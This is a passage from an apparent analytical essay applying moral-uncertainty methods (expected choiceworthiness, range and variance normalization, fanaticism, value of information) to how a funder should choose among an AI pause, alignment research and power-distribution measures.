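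Alignment research has a narrower lead over a pause. It scores one point higher under two definitions, which have a combined credence of 0.7, and one point lower under the third, which has a credence of 0.3, so its expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 points higher.

Alignment research is second-best on two definitions, but this lowers its expected choiceworthiness very little because it is never more than a point behind the winner. It can win overall without ranking first on any definition the funder gives credence to. A funder with no credence in the disempowerment definition, 0.4 in the extinction definition and 0.6 in the curtailed-potential definition should still choose alignment research, which scores 1.6 points, while each of the others scores 1.4.

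### The thresholds

Write $p_E$, $p_D$ and $p_C$ for the credences in the extinction, disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions. They add up to 1, so the comparison between alignment research and a pause simplifies:

$$EC(\text{alignment}) - EC(\text{pause}) = -p_E + p_D + p_C = 1 - 2p_E$$

A pause overtakes alignment research when $p_E$ exceeds 0.5. How the funder divides the remaining credence makes no difference, because alignment research leads by one point on both of the other definitions. The funder with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 would have to move more than 0.2 of credence to the extinction definition to change the top choice. This assumes that all of $p_E$ is on human extinction, since a pause loses its advantage if some of it is on total extinction.

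For power distribution, the division matters a great deal:

$$EC(\text{alignment}) - EC(\text{power distribution}) = 2p_E + 5p_D - p_C$$

Power distribution therefore ranks above alignment research only if

$$p_C > 2p_E + 5p_D$$

and any credences that satisfy this also put it above a pause. If the other two credences are equal, $p_C$ has to exceed seven-ninths, or about 0.78. If the funder gives no credence at all to the disempowerment definition, two-thirds is enough. If they give none to the extinction definition, they need five-sixths.

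Power distribution cannot rank first for anyone whose credence in the disempowerment definition is above one-sixth, however they divide the rest. A funder who starts with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and becomes steadily more worried about dictators may therefore never change their choice. If all the added credence comes from the extinction definition, $p_C$ can rise to 0.7 and alignment research still leads by 0.8 points. If it all comes from the disempowerment definition, power distribution takes the lead once $p_C$ passes about 0.68.

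### The triangle of credences

Any three credences that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty in one definition, and the centre for a credence of one-third in each. The two thresholds are straight lines that cut off two of the corners.

A pause leads in the corner where the extinction definition is most credible. The line at $p_E = 0.5$ crosses both adjoining sides halfway along, which leaves a small triangle with a quarter of the total area. Power distribution leads in the curtailed-potential corner. Its line crosses one side a third of the way along and the other a sixth of the way along, and the area it cuts off is the product of the two fractions:

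$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{6} = \tfrac{1}{18} \approx 5.6\%$$

Alignment research leads in the remaining 69.4%, which includes the centre.

These areas would be probabilities only if every point in the triangle were equally likely to describe a funder's credences, and there is no reason to believe that. The 69.4% figure therefore shouldn't be read as the chance that alignment research is the right choice. People who have thought about AI for years may be quite sure of their view. If each definition had a different third of funders at least 90% confident in it, a third of funders should choose each intervention, even though points that close to a corner make up only 3% of the triangle.

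The areas also depend on which definitions the triangle includes. Without the disempowerment definition, the triangle shrinks to a line between the other two. A pause leads on half of that line, power distribution on a third and alignment research on one-sixth. Most of the 69.4% comes from including the disempowerment definition, on which alignment research does particularly well.

Some people accept none of the three definitions. Adding a fourth view doesn't change the ranking if that view scores the three interventions equally, although the condition for a pause to beat alignment research becomes $p_E > p_D + p_C$ instead of $p_E > 0.5$. If it scores them unequally, it needs its own row. For instance, someone who thinks that only suffering matters may not consider extinction bad in itself and might well give a pause a very different score.

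### The Existential Choices Debate Week

The closest thing to a vote on these definitions took place on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. During the Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, members used a slider to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed that additional work would do more good by making "our extinction" less likely than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. Members cast 370 votes, according to the organiser's retrospective, *All Forum events I've been involved in*.

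Of the 84 voters who commented with their position attached, 54 (nearly two-thirds) disagreed with the statement, favouring work on better futures over work against extinction. Another 29 agreed and one was exactly neutral. These 84 may not be typical of the other 286 voters, since people with an unusual position to explain have more reason to comment.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because a footnote defined "our" and "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so the statement was about the extinction of all such life, not just humans. In a note on EA Forum, MacAskill warned that under this wording most work on AI safety and alignment counts as improving the future, not as preventing extinction. Someone who most feared that superintelligence would kill every human could therefore sincerely vote against prioritising extinction prevention. He expected few people who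 properly understood the statement to agree with it.

The comments in the *Discussion Thread* support his point. One voter followed the footnote and treated AI takeover as a reason to disagree, and another member asked whether he had moved the slider the wrong way. A different voter decided that the footnote "completely changes the meaning of the statement", ignored it and agreed fairly strongly. An organiser then considered a new definition, under which takeover by AI that wasn't conscious or morally valuable would count as extinction but a world of flourishing digital minds would not. Someone objected that people would have to agree on what is morally valuable before they could say what extinction was. In his retrospective, the organiser admits that the question was particularly hard to define precisely and that this made the discussions more difficult.

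The statement was also about where extra effort would do the most good, so people's answers depended on both values and facts. Several people agreed with it because they doubted that anyone could improve the long-term future on purpose. One wrote that better futures were probably more important but much less tractable. That person might still put most of their credence in the curtailed-potential definition. Another commenter suspected that many who disagreed would switch sides if they thought extinction within five years more likely than not, a switch that wouldn't require them to change their minds about what matters.

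The slider also had only two ends, so someone who feared permanent AI control and someone who feared a human dictator would both move it towards better futures, even though the first should fund alignment research and the second should fund measures to distribute power.

One member thought the whole exercise was a bad idea. jackva, in *jackva's quick takes*, argued that settling the question has no clear benefit, because few interventions fall predictably on one side of it, and that debating it in public alienates potential allies. The first point can be checked against the example. If the funder with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 could find out which definition was correct before spending anything, they would choose the best option on that definition, for an expected score of

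$$0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 3 = 3.0$$

Without the answer, they can achieve at most 2.3 points. Knowing it would add 0.7, almost a third of that. But the example's effects were chosen so that the definitions would lead to different rankings. If real interventions mostly help with everything, as jackva believes, knowing the answer would add much less, and estimating credences would be much less useful.

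### What surveys of AI risk measure

Surveys about AI catastrophe seem a more promising source, but a widely used question combines two of the outcomes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at Soares's Harvard talk about his book with Yudkowsky. They asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming that AI companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%. Kestin and Soares took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and they report that the 1,321 people who answered this version in that survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

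The gap between the two groups is large, though the Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone. Neither result separates the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment, so a researcher who answers 5% might mean 4% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse.

The answer can depend on the definition that the respondent already holds. Suppose someone accepts the example's baseline of 10% for extinction, 15% for loss of control and 20% for lock-in. If they think no fate is comparable to extinction, they may decide that no disempowerment is "similarly" severe and answer 10%. If they think permanent AI control is comparable, they should answer 25%. If they also count rule by a few as disempowerment of the species, they might answer 45%. They assign the same probabilities to the three outcomes in every case, and a reader couldn't tell from the answer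 which definition they used.

Separating the outcomes would improve forecasts, but it still wouldn't establish how much credence to give each definition, because two people who assign extinction the same probability may disagree completely about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be.

After the talk, 96% of the Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed. All three definitions count extinction as a catastrophe, so a person could hold any of them and agree with the statement.

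A survey could get closer by fixing the facts and asking only about values. It might describe a world in which AI systems permanently decide everything but people live comfortably, and ask how bad this would be compared with everyone dying. Similar questions about a permanent human dictatorship would separate the disempowerment definition from the curtailed-potential definition. The results would still show only how many people hold each view. A funder who learned that 40% of respondents held the extinction definition could reasonably give it a credence of 0.1 or 0.8, depending on what they thought of the arguments.

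### Using a threshold without knowing the credence

Without such data, any exact credence is a guess, including the figures of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. But the funder only needs to know which side of each threshold their credences fall on. On the equal-stakes scale, they should choose alignment research if their credence is below one-half in the extinction definition and above one-sixth in the disempowerment definition. They don't have to decide between 0.27 and 0.34 for the extinction definition, because both are below one-half. The thresholds are different on other scales.

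Thresholds also show when an argument about values is worth having. If one trustee of a foundation has credences of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3 and another has 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, they disagree sharply about what would make AI a catastrophe. But both should vote for alignment research, so they don't need to settle the disagreement. If a third trustee has a credence of 0.6 in the extinction definition, the board should discuss whether extinction really is so much worse than everything else.

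A funder close to the threshold between a pause and alignment research loses little by choosing the wrong one. At a credence of 0.55 in the extinction definition, a pause leads by only 0.1 points. At 0.9, choosing alignment research by mistake would lose 0.8 points, but a funder that confident is unlikely to be unsure whether their credence is above one-half. The choice between alignment research and power distribution is more sensitive to small changes in credence. With no credence in the extinction definition, raising the credence in the disempowerment definition from 0.1 to 0.2 turns a 0.4-point lead for power distribution into a 0.2-point lead for alignment research. A funder who leans towards power distribution should therefore think hardest about whether permanent AI control would be a catastrophe in a way that permanent human rule would not.

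## How the ranking depends on the scale used to compare the definitions

A funder with credences of 0.15 in the extinction definition, 0.15 in the disempowerment definition and 0.70 in the curtailed-potential definition should rank alignment research first on the equal-stakes scale. It scores 2.15, against 1.80 for power-distribution measures and 1.45 for a pause. On other scales, power-distribution measures rank first with the same credences and assumed effects.

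### The missing exchange rate

Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires a common scale for comparing choiceworthiness across moral theories, but the theories rarely include one, as Gustafsson (2022) notes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*.

The exchange rate between two theories can determine which option ranks highest. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2020) uses the example of total and average utilitarianism. Suppose the two theories are scaled to have equal stakes in a world with one person. In a world of billions, almost every decision that affects the size of the population then has large stakes on the total theory and tiny stakes on the average theory, so the total theory determines the choice even if the decision-maker has little credence in it. If the theories are instead scaled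 to have equal stakes in worlds with $10^{100}$ people, the average theory nearly always determines the choice.

The equal-stakes scale avoids this problem by using extinction as the common unit. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* defends a similar approach with the case of Clara. She is unsure whether beauty is good but certain that pleasure is, so she can measure the value of everything else in units of pleasure.

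Tarsney points out, however, that two theories can both value pleasure but for different reasons, in which case a unit of pleasure need not have the same value under both. A funder who isn't sure that extinction is equally bad under every definition therefore needs some other way to set the exchange rate between the definitions.

### Range and variance normalization

One way is to look at how widely each definition's scores are spread. Range normalization divides the scores by the gap between the best and the worst option:

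$$CW_i^{\text{range}}(a) = \frac{CW_i(a)}{\max_b CW_i(b) - \min_b CW_i(b)}$$

Variance normalization divides them by their standard deviation, which for $n$ options with a mean score of $m_i$ is

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_b \left(CW_i(b) - m_i\right)^2}$$

The table lists the scores for a pause, alignment research and power-distribution measures, in that order.

| Definition | Scores | Range | Standard deviation |
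|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2, 1, −1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Disempowerment | 3, 4, −1 | 5 | 2.16 |
| Curtailed potential | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.82 |

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord judge such methods by a principle of "equal say", under which views with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They measure a view's influence by how far its scores are from uniform, because a view that gives every option the same score cannot affect the choice.

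The right normalization then depends on how one measures the distance between a definition's scores and the nearest uniform set, in which every option has the same score. Straight-line distance, with the scores treated as coordinates, is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal say requires variance normalization. If distance is instead the largest gap on any single option, it equals half the range, so equal say requires range normalization. On the extinction definition, for instance, the nearest uniform set by this second measure gives every option 0.5, which is 1.5 away from both the best and worst scores.

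Their other argument borrows from the study of voting power. Giving a view a tiny amount of extra credence improves decisions, on average, by that view's own standards. If we start out almost completely ignorant about what the other views will favour, only variance normalization makes this improvement the same for every view. Both arguments therefore support variance normalization, which MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord tentatively prefer.

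They reject range normalization because of cases like this one. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose best possible outcome is ten billion happy lives and whose worst is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save this person's family. Range normalization makes the lie as bad on the second view as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so the person must tell the truth, even if their credence in the ban were only 0.000001%.

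Range normalization gives too much weight to views that sort nearly everything into two categories. In the example, all three definitions sort outcomes into catastrophes and non-catastrophes, so none gains an advantage over the others. If the funder added a view with finer gradations, the three definitions would get too much weight relative to it.

For the funder with credences of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, the results are as follows. Only comparisons within a row mean anything.

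| Scale | Pause | Alignment research | Power-distribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 1.45 | 2.15 | 1.80 |
| Range | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Variance | 1.31 | 2.11 | 2.38 |

Power distribution moves into first place because the curtailed-potential definition now counts for more. Range normalization makes each point worth half a unit on that definition, where the three interventions' scores span 2 points, but a fifth of a unit on the disempowerment definition, where they span 5.

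With either range or variance normalization, power distribution needs a credence of about 0.62 in the curtailed-potential definition if the other two credences are equal, compared with 0.78 on the equal-stakes scale. Its share of the triangle of credences rises from 5.6% to 14% with range normalization and 15% with variance normalization.

A pause ranks first in a quarter of the triangle of possible credences under both the equal-stakes scale and range normalization, but the two scales give different quarters. On the equal-stakes scale, a pause ranks first whenever the credence in the extinction definition is above one-half. With range normalization, that threshold is 0.6 if all the remaining credence is in the curtailed-potential definition, but only 0.375 if it is all in the disempowerment definition. The funder with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 should choose alignment research on all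 three scales.

One objection to equal say is that we owe fairness to people, not theories, so we do a theory no wrong by giving it little weight in a choice where, on that theory, little is at stake. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord take this objection seriously and disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They still think equal say can help when theories have no true exchange rate between them, or stop a theory with enormous stakes from dictating every choice.

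The objection is hard to answer in this example, at least for a funder who is sure how bad extinction would be. The scores already share a unit, a percentage point of catastrophe. Choosing the wrong intervention loses at most 2 points under one definition but up to 5 under another, and range normalization discards that difference.

### An option nobody would choose

The ranges also depend on which options the funder lists. Suppose the funder adds "do nothing", which scores 0 on every definition. The funder should not choose it, because alignment research scores higher on all three. But on the curtailed-potential definition, doing nothing replaces a pause, which scores 1, as the worst option. The range rises from 2 to 3, so each point is worth a third of a unit instead of a half. The ranges on the other two definitions don't change, because 0 falls between their best and worst scores.

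With credences of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, alignment research now scores 0.637 and power distribution 0.620. Including an option that the funder was never going to take has reversed the top two. Variance normalization gives the same result by a smaller margin, 1.677 to 1.671.

Splitting an option in two can also change the winner under variance normalization. A funder with credences of 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62 should put power distribution first if the list contains one pause campaign, but alignment research first if it contains two identical ones.

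This dependence on the menu can make choices go round in circles. With only two options, both methods reduce to asking which option has more credence behind it, because the better one always ends up the same distance above the worse one. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a person with three views of options A, B and C:

| Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | C, B, A |
| 0.3 | A, C, B |
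| 0.3 | B, A, C |

This person chooses B over A, C over B and then A over C. The three definitions of AI catastrophe can't produce such a cycle among the three interventions because alignment research never ranks last, but adding a fourth option could produce one.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore prefer to normalize over all the choices a person might face, weighted by how likely each was before the person had any evidence. The exchange rate then stays the same from one decision to the next, and some decisions can matter more than others on a given view. But in *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord tentatively prefer to normalize over the options actually available, as Baker (2024) points out in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*.

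The broad version is hard to use because a funder would have to know roughly where a grant falls among all the options they might ever have. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are looking for the correct standard, not a practical procedure, but this doesn't help a funder who has to decide.

In the example, though, the range over all conceivable options is easy to calculate. Under every definition, the best option would reduce the probability of catastrophe to zero and the worst would raise it to 100%. Every range is therefore 100 points, which gives the equal-stakes scale again. So a funder who likes range normalization but doesn't want irrelevant options to affect the result can still rank alignment research first.

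This agreement depends on no outcome being worse than extinction. If the curtailed-potential definition included a regime three times as bad as extinction, its range would triple and each point on its scale would count for a third as much. A funder who took that possibility seriously would therefore give less weight to the only definition under which it matters.

### Normalizing over outcomes

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* normalizes over possible outcomes instead of options. It considers five methods, each of which makes all views agree on a different quantity:

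| Method | What all views agree on |
|---|---|
| Range | The gap between the best and worst possible outcomes |
| Best-zero | The gap between the best outcome and one of zero value |
| Worst-zero | The gap between the worst outcome and one of zero value |
| Variance | The variance of value over outcomes |
| Standard value | The gap between two chosen outcomes, such as the actual world with and without one stubbed toe |

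MacAskill and Assadi use these five methods to compare views on which goodness has an upper limit with views on which it has none. They ask whether the best futures could be better on a limited view than on an unlimited one, which might help defend the idea that nearly all futures are either excellent or almost worthless. None of the methods gives that result. Under range and best-zero, the best futures are equally good on both views. Under the other three, they are worse on the limited view if badness can go further than goodness on that view.

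The choice between these methods could greatly affect how power-distribution measures rank. Suppose the best and worst futures are worth 1 and −100 on the limited view, and 100 and −100 on the unlimited view. Worst-zero leaves these numbers unchanged. Best-zero multiplies the limited view's numbers by 100, so its worst future is worth −10,000. Preventing a cruel permanent regime then becomes far more urgent on the limited view than anything is on the unlimited view.

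Normalizing the three definitions over outcomes can undo the effect of normalizing them over options. At the four outcomes' baseline probabilities, the standard deviation of value is 0.30 on the extinction definition, 0.43 on the disempowerment definition and 0.50 on the curtailed-potential definition. Dividing by these favours the extinction definition, since its catastrophe is the rarest. With credences of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70, alignment research scores 4.70, a pause 3.45 and power distribution 3.37. Power distribution therefore ranks last if the funder divides by the standard deviation over outcomes, but first if the funder uses the standard deviation over options.

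### Gustafsson's objection from sequences of choices

Gustafsson's main objection is that normalizing over the available options can lead someone to make a series of choices that they know in advance is worse on every view they take seriously.

His case is easy to adapt to AI funding. A funder splits their credence equally between the disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions. New evidence will soon shift the split to 60–40, but the funder can't predict which definition it will favour. They will then choose between a specialised grant, which scores 5 on the definition that has gained credence and 1 on the other, and a general grant, which scores 4 on both.

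Range and variance normalization both recommend the specialised grant, because with two options they simply follow the more credible definition. Now suppose that the disempowerment definition is correct. The chance that the evidence favours it is 60%, so the expected score of always choosing the specialised grant is

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

The calculation is the same if the curtailed-potential definition is correct. Always choosing the general grant would score 4 under either definition, so the funder loses 0.6 points in expectation compared with that policy, and could have worked this out beforehand.

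In the first version of the case, the evidence also determines which grants are on offer, which may seem odd. The recommended plan still loses, by 5.3 to 6 for the same shift in credence, in a second version where a random event unrelated to the evidence determines the options.

A funder could avoid the loss by normalizing over all the plans available at the start, but then the right grant today would depend on options that no longer exist, which Gustafsson finds implausible. He also objects to normalizing over all possible options. Total utilitarianism has no best possible option, so the range is undefined. Weighting the options by what someone believed before they had any evidence makes today's decision depend on beliefs they may have abandoned long ago.

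These replies are weaker than the original objection. Gustafsson accepts that expected choiceworthiness never leads to this kind of loss as long as the exchange rate is fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. At a rate of one to one, for instance, the specialised grant scores 3.4 and the general grant 4, so the funder chooses correctly. Normalizing once, over everything, also fixes the rate. The objection is therefore a good reason not to recalculate the ranges for every new list of grants, but it doesn't show which fixed rate to use.

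### When one definition has much higher stakes

A funder might also think that the definitions really do differ in how much is at stake. Suppose each catastrophe on the curtailed-potential definition is $k$ times as bad as a catastrophe on the other two. Power distribution then ranks above alignment research if

$$k > \frac{2p_E + 5p_D}{p_C}$$

At credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, this requires $k$ to exceed 5.25. If the credence in the curtailed-potential definition is only 0.05, and the rest is split equally between the other two, $k$ must exceed 66.5.

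That value of $k$ is easy to reach. If the curtailed-potential definition concerns a future of a trillion people, and the other two concern only the eight billion now alive, $k$ is 125. A funder who is 95% confident that the curtailed-potential definition is wrong should then still put power distribution first. Likewise, a funder with a credence of 0.05 in the extinction definition should rank a pause above alignment research if the stakes are more than 19 times as high on that definition as on the others.

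Any credence above zero can have this effect if $k$ is large enough. At a credence of one in a million, a $k$ of about 3.5 million is enough. This is the problem of fanaticism, in which a view with very little credence controls the decision because its stakes are so high. Baker compares it to Pascal's Mugging, Bostrom's thought experiment in which a mugger promises an astronomical reward for handing over a wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value.

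A funder with 5% credence and a $k$ of 125 isn't obviously being fanatical, since people insure their houses against much less likely losses. But the formula applies in the same way to this funder and to the one with a credence of one in a million, and nobody has found a convincing cutoff between the two.

Baker tests several remedies. One is to cap the stakes any view can have. But on total utilitarianism, each additional happy person makes the world better by the same amount, so the stakes have no limit. A funder with any credence in a view like that would have to rule it out before using the cap.

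Aversion to risk doesn't remove the problem either. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person might weight a good outcome by the square of its probability, so that a 5% chance counts as 0.25%. If the funder with a 0.05 credence in the curtailed-potential definition reasons this way, the threshold for $k$ rises from 66.5 to about 1,126, but a large enough $k$ still exceeds it. Some theories ignore very small probabilities, but 5% is probably too large to ignore. These theories also imply that it is worth accepting a tiny chance of doom for a near-certain penny.

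Baker finds more promise in a utility function that levels off, so that ever higher stakes add less and less. His example is

$$U(x) = 100 \tanh(x/100)$$

which never rises above 100. This stops a tiny credence from taking over, but it can also silence a view that the funder firmly believes. Take $k = 1{,}000$ and a credence of 0.9 in the curtailed-potential definition, with 0.05 in each of the others. On the curtailed-potential definition, power distribution is now better than alignment research by 1,000 points. But their scores of 3,000 and 2,000 both become almost exactly 100, so the other two definitions decide the matter. Power distribution comes last, with 89.9 against 90.25 for each of the others. Baker has a similar case, and adds that someone unsure about morality should also be unsure whether this much caution is appropriate.

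A funder could instead disregard any view they know to be false, even if they still give it some credence. This seems to deal with the mugger, since we plausibly know that he is lying. Baker doubts that it works for moral views, partly because any theory has amplified versions, which rank every option the same way but have higher stakes throughout. The arguments for a theory support its amplified versions equally well, so it is hard to see how anyone could know that they are all false.

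Amplified versions make the exchange rate very fragile. Suppose the funder with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 lowers the 0.4 to 0.39 and gives the remaining 0.01 to an amplified version of the curtailed-potential definition. Power distribution then ranks first if the amplified version has more than 171 times the stakes of the original.

Normalization prevents this, because multiplying every score on a definition by $k$ also multiplies its range and standard deviation by $k$, so $k$ cancels out. But it removes reasonable differences in stakes along with the absurd ones. Baker imagines someone split equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duties to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion that recommends taking it easy. Intuitively, this person should give much more to charity than to bowling, yet normalization gives both views the same influence. In the AI case, a funder who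 cares about a trillion future people could not make them count for more than the eight billion alive today.

The remaining option is to accept fanaticism, which Baker thinks would make it a priority to study the theories with the highest stakes, including religious and mystical ones. If some of these have infinite stakes in opposite directions, the totals are undefined and there is no ranking. He concludes that fanaticism counts heavily against expected choiceworthiness and in favour of rules that don't add up stakes across theories.

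The damage may be smaller for this choice than Baker's general argument suggests. Even great uncertainty about how much is at stake in the future doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same on every definition. If a funder thinks there is a 10% chance that all catastrophes are a thousand times worse than they seem, every score rises by the same factor and alignment research keeps its rank. The multiplier matters only if the funder has reason to think the stakes are higher on one definition than on the others.

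## How the ranking depends on disputed effects of the interventions

With credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a dispute about extinction affects the ranking more than an equally large dispute about lock-in. All three definitions count extinction as a catastrophe, two count loss of control, and only one counts rule by a few. If an intervention changes these risks by $\Delta E$, $\Delta L$ and $\Delta K$ percentage points, its total on the equal-stakes scale is

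$$EC = -(\Delta E + 0.7\,\Delta L + 0.4\,\Delta K)$$

Alignment research scores only 2.3 to a pause's 1.9, so a modest correction can reverse their order. Suppose again that alignment research does nothing about the share $g$ of loss-of-control risk that is gradual. Its total is then $2.3 - 2.1g$, and a pause overtakes it once $g$ exceeds about 19%. Power distribution would rank first only if it removed more than 8.25 points of lock-in, over twice the assumed 4.

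The effect of a pause on lock-in is the most awkward entry, because people disagree about its sign.

### If a pause makes lock-in less likely

Suppose a pause lowers the risk of lock-in by 2 points instead of raising it by 2, perhaps because societies use the time to protect their checks and balances. Its scores on the three definitions become 2, 3 and 5, and it ranks first on every scale considered so far.

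| Scale | Pause | Alignment research | Power-distribution measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Range | 1.05 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Variance | 2.50 | 1.44 | 0.58 |

This pause also ranks above power-distribution measures under each definition, so those measures can't rank first whatever the funder's credences are. Alignment research can still rank first on the equal-stakes scale, but only if the funder has more than half their credence in the disempowerment definition.

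A funder who doesn't know the sign can give each possibility a probability, as *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* does with doubts about facts. If $q$ is the probability that a pause lowers lock-in, then

$$EC(\text{pause}) = 3.5q + 1.9(1 - q) = 1.9 + 1.6q$$

which exceeds 2.3 when $q$ is above 25%. On the range and variance scales, the threshold is about 22%.

The funder can therefore think it quite likely that a pause makes lock-in worse and still rank the pause first, as long as the pause adds less than 1 point to the expected risk of lock-in. A 75% chance of adding 2 points and a 25% chance of removing 2 comes to exactly 1 added point, so the pause ranks first if its chance of removing 2 points is above 25%. This threshold holds on the equal-stakes scale for anyone with equal credence in the extinction and disempowerment definitions, because the pause's one-point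 lead on the first cancels its one-point deficit on the second.

The threshold depends on the two possible effects being the same size. If a pause that went wrong added 6 points of lock-in, while one that went well still removed 2, the probability of the good result would have to exceed 62.5%. A 6-point increase is plausible for a moratorium whose enforcers might keep their powers.

### Redesigning alignment research

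A funder can also change the intervention. Suppose a grant for alignment research also pays for the audits for secret loyalties that 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends, and the combination lowers the risk of lock-in by 1 point instead of raising it by 2.

| Definition | Alignment research with audits | Power-distribution measures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1 | −1 | 2 |
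| Disempowerment | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Curtailed potential | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Alignment research with audits now dominates power-distribution measures, meaning that it scores higher on every definition. Changing the credences in the three definitions can't reverse this order. Rescaling a definition's scores can't either, because multiplying them by a positive number leaves the difference positive. The worries about exchange rates and fanaticism therefore don't affect this comparison unless the funder adds a fourth view that ranks the two differently.

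The assumed effects could still be wrong, but the package would dominate as long as it added less than 1 point of lock-in. If the audits merely cancelled the lock-in that alignment research adds, for example, the package would score 4 on the curtailed-potential definition and still dominate.

Audits also cost money. If they took half the grant, and the remaining research achieved half as much against extinction and loss of control, the scores would be 0.5, 2 and 3. The package would then tie with power distribution on the curtailed-potential definition and stay ahead on the other two.

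Power-distribution measures could also be improved by sharing no dangerous capabilities, so that they added no extinction risk. This version would score 0, 0 and 4, which the audited package still beats. But if it removed more than 5 points of lock-in, neither option would dominate the other. The audits also guard against concentrated power, so a funder who buys the package as alignment research is also paying for some power distribution.

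If the favourable pause is also available, it ties with the audited package at 3.5. Both score 5 on the curtailed-potential definition, which therefore drops out of the comparison:

$$EC(\text{pause}) - EC(\text{alignment with audits}) = p_E - p_D$$

The pause wins if the funder gives more credence to the extinction definition than to the disempowerment definition, and loses if they give less, regardless of how much they fear a human dictator. This is true only on the equal-stakes scale. If the two credences are equal, range and variance normalization both favour the pause, since they give each point less weight on the disempowerment definition.

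### What it is worth to find out

Before spending the money, a funder could try to learn whether a pause would do good or harm, or think harder about the definitions. In the "Moral Information" chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues explain how to value both. Their method comes from ordinary decision analysis, and they illustrate it with Jonny, an ice cream seller who can rent a beach stall for $10. He will take in $50 if the day is sunny and nothing if it rains. At even odds, renting the stall earns him $15 on average. If he knew the weather in advance, he would rent only on sunny days and earn $20 on average, so a perfect forecast is worth $5 to him.

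The value of information is the expected score of the best choice with the information, minus the expected score of the best choice without it. If $j$ stands for each thing the funder might learn, this is

$$\sum_j P(j)\,\max_a EC(a \mid j) \; - \; \max_a EC(a)$$

Information has value only if it might change what someone does. Jonny gains nothing from hearing that it will be sunny, because he would have rented the stall anyway.

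If alignment research is the original version, without audits, and the pause's disputed effect is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, the pause leads with an expected score of 2.7. A funder who learns that the effect is favourable will fund the pause, which then scores 3.5. If they learn that it is unfavourable, they will switch to alignment research, which scores 2.3. The average is 2.9, so learning the sign of the effect is worth 0.2 points.

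Learning the correct definition is worth more. If the sign of a pause's effect on lock-in is still unknown, a pause scores 2, 3 and 3 on the three definitions, an average of 2.7. The best available scores are still 2, 4 and 3, so a funder who knew the correct definition would average 3.0 points, 0.3 more than without that knowledge. All of the gain comes from the disempowerment definition, the only one that would lead the funder to choose something other than a pause. When the pause was certain to add lock-in, the same knowledge was worth 0.7 points, because the best choice without it averaged only 2.3.

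A funder who learned both answers would score 3.4 on average, a gain of 0.7, compared with 0.5 from the two answers separately. Knowing the sign matters most to a funder who already knows that the curtailed-potential definition is correct, because only that definition counts lock-in.

If a grant's effects are proportional to its size, these figures mean that the funder should be willing to spend up to 7% of a fixed budget to learn the sign, or up to 10% to learn the correct definition. MacAskill and colleagues reach a higher figure for a foundation choosing between malaria nets and better conditions for hens. Its leader has 99% credence that the hens' conditions don't matter, but if they do, the hen grant does 38 times as much good as the nets. She should be willing to spend $3.7 million to learn the answer before making a $10 million grant.

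Certainty about ethics is unavailable, so MacAskill and colleagues also calculate the value of less reliable information. If the majority of philosophers were right 90% of the time, consulting the literature would be worth $2.3 million to the foundation. At 75% it would be worth about $300,000, and at 70% nothing, because the nets would still rank higher even if most philosophers favoured the hens.

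The funder's case has similar cutoffs. At even odds on the sign, a study that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.12 points, and one that is right 75% of the time or less is worth nothing. If a study less than 75% reliable found the sign unfavourable, the funder would still put the chance of a favourable sign above 25% and would still fund the pause. An argument about whether the disempowerment definition is correct is worth 0.2 points if it is 90% reliable, and nothing if it is 70% reliable or less. I doubt arguments about anything this contested are reliable enough to be worth much, although people sometimes change their minds about ethics for good reasons.

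A weak study is worth more to a funder whose prior is close to the threshold. If the prior probability of a favourable sign is 30%, a study that is right only 70% of the time is worth 0.09 points, because an unfavourable result would change the funder's choice.

The funder may be able to wait for the evidence before deciding. Carlsmith supports "building the brakes", or gaining the ability to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Building that ability would also leave time to learn more about lock-in before anyone used it.

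### What past agreements suggest about the sign

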